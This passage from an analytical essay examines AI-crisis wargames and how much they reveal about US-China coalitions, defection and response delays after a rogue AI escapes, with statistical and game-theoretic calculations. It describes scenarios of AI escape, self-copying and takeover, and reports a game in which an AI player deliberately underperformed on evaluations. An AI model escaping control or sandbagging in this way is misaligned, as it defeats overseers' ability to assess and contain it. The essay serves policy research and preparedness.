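Popular accounts of a wargame can also emphasize the wrong warning. When the Japanese gamed their 1942 attack on Midway, someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet. The planners should have taken that question seriously, but their plan depended on surprise and there was no time to write another, so they did not even order more searches. Historians like to tell instead how the umpires refloated an aircraft carrier that the dice had sunk. Rubel defends the umpires, because the dice had given a very improbable hit to a type of bomber that rarely hit ships.

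### Four runs out of four

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted to cooperate with China once they knew that AI agents were responsible. Four runs are not quite enough to rule out the possibility that fewer than half of such groups would want this. If the true rate were 47 per cent, the chance of four in a row would be 0.47⁴, or about 5 per cent, and the usual standard rejects a rate only if it would produce such a result less than 5 per cent of the time.

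For *n* runs that all turn out the same way, the lowest rate that passes this test is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*.

| Runs, all with the same result | Lowest rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

There is good reason to expect the true rate to be higher than 47 per cent, and it may well be close to 100, since containing the agents without China would be almost impossible. But the four runs add less evidence for a high rate than "every time" suggests.

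The calculation also overstates how much the runs show, because it treats them as independent and the players as representative. RAND chose many players for their interest in AI, and all four groups faced the same scenario. If its wording pushed every group towards cooperation, another hundred runs would only measure that effect more precisely. Armstrong advises holding about ten sessions, five with one description of the situation and five with another, and running more if the results differ a lot.

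### Who plays, what they risk and which runs reach print

People mostly take part in AI exercises because they already care about AI. If 80 per cent of worried officials would support a joint shutdown but only 40 per cent of the rest would, and one official in five were worried, overall support would be 48 per cent. In an exercise that attracted only worried officials, it would be 80 per cent. Repeating the exercise with the same kind of volunteer would not correct the overestimate.

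The effect of low stakes is harder to assess, since they could push players either way. Rubel finds players more aggressive than real commanders because nobody dies, no subordinates protest at being put in danger, and players have no reason to save anything for later. That would lead to more cheating and more wars in games than in reality. But players also risk nothing by making promises, which would lead to too many coalitions.

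There is some evidence that people who are pretending behave much as they would if they believed the situation was real. In Stanley Milgram's experiment, 65 per cent of people obeyed every order to give what they thought were electric shocks. Armstrong describes a later study in which 30 people only acted out the experiment, and 80 per cent obeyed fully. Psychology students whom Milgram asked to predict the result guessed 1 per cent. The role-players came far closer than the students to the real result, but they obeyed more often than the real participants, as Rubel would expect.

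Organisers also need to justify what they spent. Rubel says people have little incentive to criticise a game after investing heavily in it, and that contractors who hope for more work have a reason to tell sponsors what they want to hear. In AI exercises, the organisers often want to warn people, and in Intelligence Rising the facilitators who judged the play also wrote up the findings. Even an honest organiser will look for a lesson to report after four hours in which little happened.

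Accurate accounts can still mislead readers if players write up some endings more often than others. Suppose that of 40 games, half end in catastrophe and half in a dull compromise. If players write up three in ten of the catastrophes and one in ten of the compromises, readers will find six catastrophes and two compromises, and will think that the humans lose three quarters of the time. The AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times, but the detailed accounts by players cover only four games, so readers can learn hardly anything from them about how often each ending occurs.

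### A better study

Researchers could do much better than this with existing methods. For example, they could use separate American and Chinese committees in each run to test whether a tested hotline between the two governments makes a joint response to a rogue AI more likely. The organisers would pair groups with similar experience of government and AI, then toss a coin to decide which group in each pair got the hotline. Everything else would stay the same, including the time allowed.

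Organisers would have to define the outcomes before the first run. Cooperation could mean that both committees order the shutdown of the same listed systems within 48 hours of scenario time. Defection could mean that a committee's secret instructions to its own officials contradict what it has promised. Delay would be the scenario time between the first evidence of the rogue AI and the joint order, so turns would have to represent hours instead of months. Without these definitions, an organiser could decide after the game that two committees had cooperated when they had only exchanged polite messages.

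Adjudicators with no part in designing the game would decide what each action achieved, using a table of odds fixed in advance. They would not know which groups had the hotline, unless the transcripts revealed it. Other people, also unaware of which groups had it, would code the results. The organisers could repeat the study with a second scenario written by someone else, and with a table of odds from someone who thinks a rogue AI would be easy to contain. If the hotline helped under only one table, its benefit would depend on the assumed odds.

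Four runs of each version would be too few. Suppose three of the four groups with a hotline cooperate and none of the four without one do. If the hotline made no difference, the coin tosses would still put all three cooperating groups in the same version 25 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5³). The organisers would need at least 25 pairs of runs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in cooperation from 40 to 80 per cent. With 12 players and two hours a run, 25 pairs would take 1,200 participant-hours, which is less than RAND's series had used by October 2025.

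The same groups could also play a disguised past crisis, as Green's students did with the Euphrates dispute. If they failed to reproduce the decisions made in that crisis, there would be less reason to trust their role-play as a guide to a rogue AI crisis. The organisers should publicly register the whole plan before they start and publish every run afterwards, including those in which the players lost interest, misread the briefing or agreed on everything within ten minutes.

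## What the exercises suggest about coalitions, defection and delay

Until someone runs a study like that, the only comparison available is between exercises that differ in several ways at once.

| Exercise | Sides played | AI visibly rogue? | Coalition? | Did it hold? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (43 runs) | US, China, companies | No, dice decide at the end | In a few runs | Usually at least one party cheated | Safety roll or war |
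| Washington game based on *AI 2027* | Rival states, AI | Yes | Yes, a joint shutdown | Yes | AI in hiding, most players expected to lose |
| American-led pause | US, China, companies, AI | No escape reported | Yes, a pause | Yes | Humans won |
| "Optimal China" | US, China, companies, AI | No, tests missed the problem | No | – | AIs won |
| Robot Insurgency (4 runs) | US officials | Yes, from the second turn | All groups wanted one | Not tested | Advice to the president |
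| Two Moonshots (6 runs) | US officials | No | Players disagreed | Not tested | Advice to the president |
| Laboratory incident, April 2025 | US agencies, foreign actors including China | Unclear to players | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| European cabinets (3 countries) | One cabinet per session | No, criminals used the model | Talks too slow | Not tested | Advice on preparedness |

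### Why RAND's players wanted a coalition and racing teams seldom formed one

All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to work with China, but teams in Intelligence Rising rarely agreed even to slow down. The groups probably differed because RAND's players knew for certain that an AI was attacking them.

In a run of Intelligence Rising in Paris, a warning was not enough to make the players cooperate. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team blocked all chip exports to China, and no team put resources into safety research. The moderator told the players that on this course an AI catastrophe was only a matter of time, and that they might avoid it if they collaborated, but they kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without being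 sure it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and wiped out humanity.

The players had little reason to doubt the moderator. But while a catastrophe is still in the future, each team can hope that its own system will be the safe one and fear that its rival will build one anyway. Once an AI has escaped, building a system first no longer protects anyone.

A coalition doesn't require an escape either, since the American-led pause began with a president who was already alarmed. Players can also be certain that an AI is dangerous and be wrong. According to a second-hand account of another AI Futures Project exercise, the Western AI was on the humans' side, but the other players did not know this. Whenever Western governments tried to draw out its abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which they took as a sign that it was dangerous. The person playing the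 AI said afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. Rivals could easily have formed a coalition against it because of this misunderstanding.

Another possible explanation is that nobody played China in Robot Insurgency, so no player could refuse on its behalf. The format may also have encouraged agreement. Smith and colleagues had players discuss courses of action proposed by their fictional staffs. If these included an approach to Beijing, every group would have considered it, even if it would not have thought of the idea itself. Still, the Washington game did have rival states, and they agreed to a joint shutdown. This shows that a coalition can form when rivals are played, although one game cannot show how often a rival would obstruct it.

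Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME about scenario planning that began in 2022, in which officials played American and Chinese actions against each other to see how the race might go. The officials met in the White House Situation Room and came from departments including Defense, State, Energy and Commerce. Their choices would be more informative than those of most players in the table, but the details are classified and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

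The table best fits the third explanation, that a coalition forms when the country in the lead wants one. The United States was ahead in both the American-led pause and "Optimal China", but a pause happened only in the game where Washington wanted one. RAND's players, who also spoke for the leading country, wanted a deal after an AI had escaped but disagreed about one in Two Moonshots, where no AI had escaped. Certainty about the threat still matters on this view, because an escape can make the leading country want a deal, as can electing an alarmed president.

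Real leaders may be harder to alarm than the players in these exercises. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House until August 2025, told TIME that many people there were sceptical that AI would rapidly improve itself.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation becomes more stable when governments think the added risk of hurrying outweighs the benefit of being first. Its model gives both countries the same information and beliefs. That simplification is reasonable for two governments that have watched the same AI attack them both, but it does not fit "Optimal China", where Beijing was afraid and Washington was not.

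Players in quite different exercises were ready to cooperate once they saw the AI itself as the danger. This happened in the early structured runs of Intelligence Rising, in Robot Insurgency, in the Washington game and in the American-led pause. It is the most believable finding about coalitions, though many of the players already worried about AI. The unanimity among RAND's players is weaker evidence because the scenario settled the facts for them and left Beijing out.

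Agreements may be rare in Intelligence Rising partly because its rules give each team its own conditions for victory. But the safety check is calculated in a way that rewards teams for merging their projects. Teams mostly did not merge, so their reluctance probably also came partly from the roles they were playing.

### Breaking a deal and refusing one

The failures to cooperate in these games need different remedies, though people often call them all defection. In the simplest kind, a party signs an agreement and secretly continues the work it restricts, as Microsoft did in one example from Intelligence Rising. Inspectors could discourage this if they had a good chance of finding the hidden work.

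A party may instead keep its promise until breaking it could decide the race. Inspectors are less useful then, because the other parties may be unable to respond by the time a violation is reported. The remedy is to make a sudden breakthrough harder, for instance by keeping every party far enough from the most dangerous AI that one that cheated would need months to reach it. In Intelligence Rising, teams that negotiated only near the end did not have this safety margin.

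In "Optimal China", the United States signed no agreement, so it had none to break and inspectors would have had nothing to check. Calling this defection would suggest that a better treaty could have solved the problem, but Washington did not want any treaty.

Refusal to cooperate recurs most clearly across the different exercise designs. The Paris teams would not collaborate, the American side in "Optimal China" would not pause, and some players in Two Moonshots wanted to speed up or hinder China before anyone had offered them terms. The evidence that parties would secretly continue development comes mainly from Intelligence Rising, whose facilitators could ask each party privately whether it wanted to cheat. The approaching end of the game may be much of the reason for last-minute seizures.

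Among the exercises in the table, no member of a coalition betrayed it after an AI had visibly escaped. But only the Washington game is known to have given players the opportunity, and one coalition could hold even if betrayal were common.

### How much trust a coalition needs

Two governments can both want a coalition and still fail to form one. Suppose each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to join in shutting down data centres that a rogue AI has infected. Using invented scores, each government gets 4 if both join. A government that defends only its own networks gets 3, whatever the other does. One that joins when the other does not gets 0, because it has switched off machines it needed while the AI keeps running in the other country.

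If the other government joins with probability *p*, joining is worth 4*p* on average and acting alone is worth 3, so joining is better only if *p* is greater than 75 per cent. If each government thinks the other is 70 per cent likely to join, both act alone and get 3, although each would have got 4 if both had joined.

In this game, abandoning a willing partner reduces a government's own payoff from 4 to 3, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma that Root uses for the race to AGI. Neither government therefore has a reason to cheat if it expects the other to join. A race can turn into this kind of game when an AI escapes, if both governments think they need each other to stop it.

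More generally, let *J* be the payoff when both join, *S* the payoff from acting alone and *L* the payoff from being abandoned. When *J* is greater than *S* and *S* is greater than *L*, joining pays if

*p* > (*S* − *L*)/(*J* − *L*).

| Situation | Both join (*J*) | Act alone (*S*) | Abandoned (*L*) | Chance of joining needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Inspectors quickly reveal that the other side has not joined | 4 | 3 | 2 | 50% |
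| Joining means giving up a lead worth 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 88% |
| Both of these changes | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 75% |
| The attack has already destroyed the lead | 4 | 2 | 0 | 50% |

Inspectors lower the threshold here even if they don't make anyone more honest, because a government that learns early that it alone has shut down its machines can turn them back on before it loses much. In the starting case, misplaced trust lowers a government's payoff by 3 compared with acting alone, but by only 1 with quick inspection.

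A lead has the opposite effect, because if the leading country has to stop its most advanced AI to join, it gives something up whether or not its partner is reliable. With a lead worth 0.5, good inspection just about makes up for the loss. With a lead worth 1 or more, joining never beats acting alone, even if the partner is certain to join. The American side in "Optimal China" was roughly in this position, and a more trustworthy China would not have persuaded it to join.

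The last row helps explain why a disaster might bring rivals together. Once an attack has destroyed the leader's advantage, acting alone is worth less, and the leader can accept more doubt about its partner. But if the AI has crippled China's data centres and left most American ones running, the United States has more of a lead to protect than before.

Each additional partner also makes the coalition more fragile if everyone has to take part. Suppose each of the others has an independent 90 per cent chance of joining. With two others, the chance that both join is 81 per cent, which is above the 75 per cent threshold. With three, the chance that all join falls to about 73 per cent, and joining is no longer worthwhile. RAND's players wanted help from China, other governments and private companies, so they would need either very reliable partners or a plan that still worked if one dropped out.

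In the example so far, no government gains by betraying its partner. Suppose instead that a government can pretend to join, continue its research and get a payoff of 5 while its partner shuts down. If inspectors have a chance *v* of catching it, and getting caught reduces its payoff to 1, cheating is worth 5 − 4*v* on average. Cooperation is worth 4, so inspectors need a more than 25 per cent chance of catching a cheat to make cheating the worse choice. If successful cheating is worth 9, they need a more than 62.5 per cent chance (5 ÷ 8).

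Abraham and colleagues cite earlier researchers who recommended real-time access to the most advanced models and penalties for breaking an agreement. The access could raise *v* considerably, but penalties would do little to deter a government that expected its secret project to win the race.

### Where a response loses time

A joint response loses time in five stages. The first is detection, which lasts from the AI's escape until somebody notices that something is wrong. The second is attribution, when responders establish that an AI is responsible and whose it is. Each government then has to decide what it wants, negotiate with the others, and carry out what they agree.

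Exercises mostly skip detection, so the best evidence on it comes from July 2026, when OpenAI stopped its tests 22 days after an early alert. Governments need information from developers to speed up attribution, and Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement as leverage to get more of it. This could work on a company that wants government contracts, but probably not on one in a rival country.

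RAND's players had several reasons to hesitate. They expected emergency measures to do serious economic damage but did not know how much, and they asked for better estimates. They also wanted rules of engagement for an opponent unlike any the United States had faced. Officials could prepare the estimates and rules before a crisis, along with the backups for finance, food and health care systems that players in all four runs wanted. Backups would make a shutdown easier to recover from and less frightening to order.

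Negotiation could take longest if the two governments had never discussed the problem. Some preparation has begun. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe discussing loss of control with Chinese counterparts on a trip to China about two weeks before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. They went as researchers and policy specialists, not government representatives. Such conversations can build familiarity with the danger, which is part of what RAND's players wanted from a back channel, but they do not give anyone the authority to order a shutdown.

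The effect of a delay depends on how fast the AI spreads. If its copies double every *d* days, a delay of *T* days multiplies their number by 2 to the power *T*/*d*. The next table gives this multiplier for a hypothetical response that takes 42 days.

| Period | Length | Doubling every 12 days | Every 6 days | Every 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 12 days | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Attribution | 6 days | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4 |
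| Decision | 3 days | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Negotiation | 9 days | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Execution | 12 days | 2.0 | 4.0 | 16 |
| Whole response | 42 days | 11 | 128 | 16,384 |

If the number of copies doubles every six days, one copy becomes 128 in 42 days. If the governments had agreed beforehand what to do, saving the nine days of negotiation, there would be about 45. Without a prior agreement, they could still save up to six days by negotiating while their analysts worked on attribution, which would leave as few as 64. Cutting the decision from three days to two would reduce the original 128 by only about 11 per cent, even though exercises portray crisis meetings in more detail than any other part of the response.

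Slowing the AI's spread can help more than any of these savings. If defenders lengthen the doubling time from three days to six, the final number falls from 16,384 to 128. To get the same result by acting faster, they would have to cut the whole response from 42 days to 21. This supports the RAND players' idea of strengthening networks and isolating suspect data centres before they knew who was responsible, as long as those steps slowed the AI down.

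### When the doubling calculation fails

An AI cannot keep doubling after it runs out of compute. If it can reach only enough computers for 32 copies, a single copy that doubles every six days fills them on day 30, when execution begins in this example, and the last 12 days add no copies. If it doubles every three days, it reaches the limit on day 15, before anyone has established what it is. A fixed limit therefore makes the early periods more important and the later ones less so, at least for the number of copies.

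The calculation also assumes that nothing happens during execution until the final day, whereas in practice people would be shutting down machines throughout. If copies double every six days, responders have to remove about 11 per cent of them each day to keep the number steady. If they remove only 5 per cent a day, the number will keep growing even though they appear to be making progress. They may remove fewer copies if they also switch off the defensive AIs that help them search.

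Even a very thorough shutdown may delay a rogue AI only briefly. If responders miss one of the 128 copies, it can multiply back to 128 in another 42 days, assuming that computers are available and it spreads as fast as before. In the Washington game, players feared an AI that was hiding on a few machines. They cared much more about whether any capable copy survived than about how many there had been.

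Copies may also become more dangerous even if their number stays the same. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler says the AI character grew more capable each round, including at training more powerful AI systems. An AI that has used up its compute might spend the remaining time improving itself or winning over officials. The calculation would then put the harm from delay at zero when it was large.

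An AI might instead choose to grow slowly. In one AI Futures Project exercise, none of the AIs shared human values, but they largely refused to set off a rapid rise to superintelligence because they doubted they could control the result. Copying itself is less risky for an AI than building a smarter one, but each copy gives people another chance to notice. A patient AI might therefore make few copies, so each day's delay would do less harm but detection would take longer.

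The most common finding about delay is that people lose time because they do not know what they are facing. RAND's players struggled over who was responsible, and the European cabinets spent time debating whether they had a national crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology built this uncertainty into its laboratory incident, so its appearance there is not a result of the exercise. But nobody designed it into the July attack, and the responders still lost most of their time before they understood what was happening.

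The belief that negotiation would be too slow has less support. Both the American and the European officials held it, but neither group had to bargain with anyone playing a rival government. The rivals in the Washington game did reach an agreement, and it is unclear how much of the delay came from their talks.

The lengths of time in the exercises mostly come from the scenario or the rules. RAND chose the week between its two turns, and the months that the Washington players needed may reflect the length of a round. These choices can have large effects. If a round represents 90 days and the AI's copies double every six days, they double 15 times in a round. A facilitator who makes a shutdown take effect at the end of the round instead of the beginning gives the AI 32,768 times as many copies, unless it runs out of compute first.
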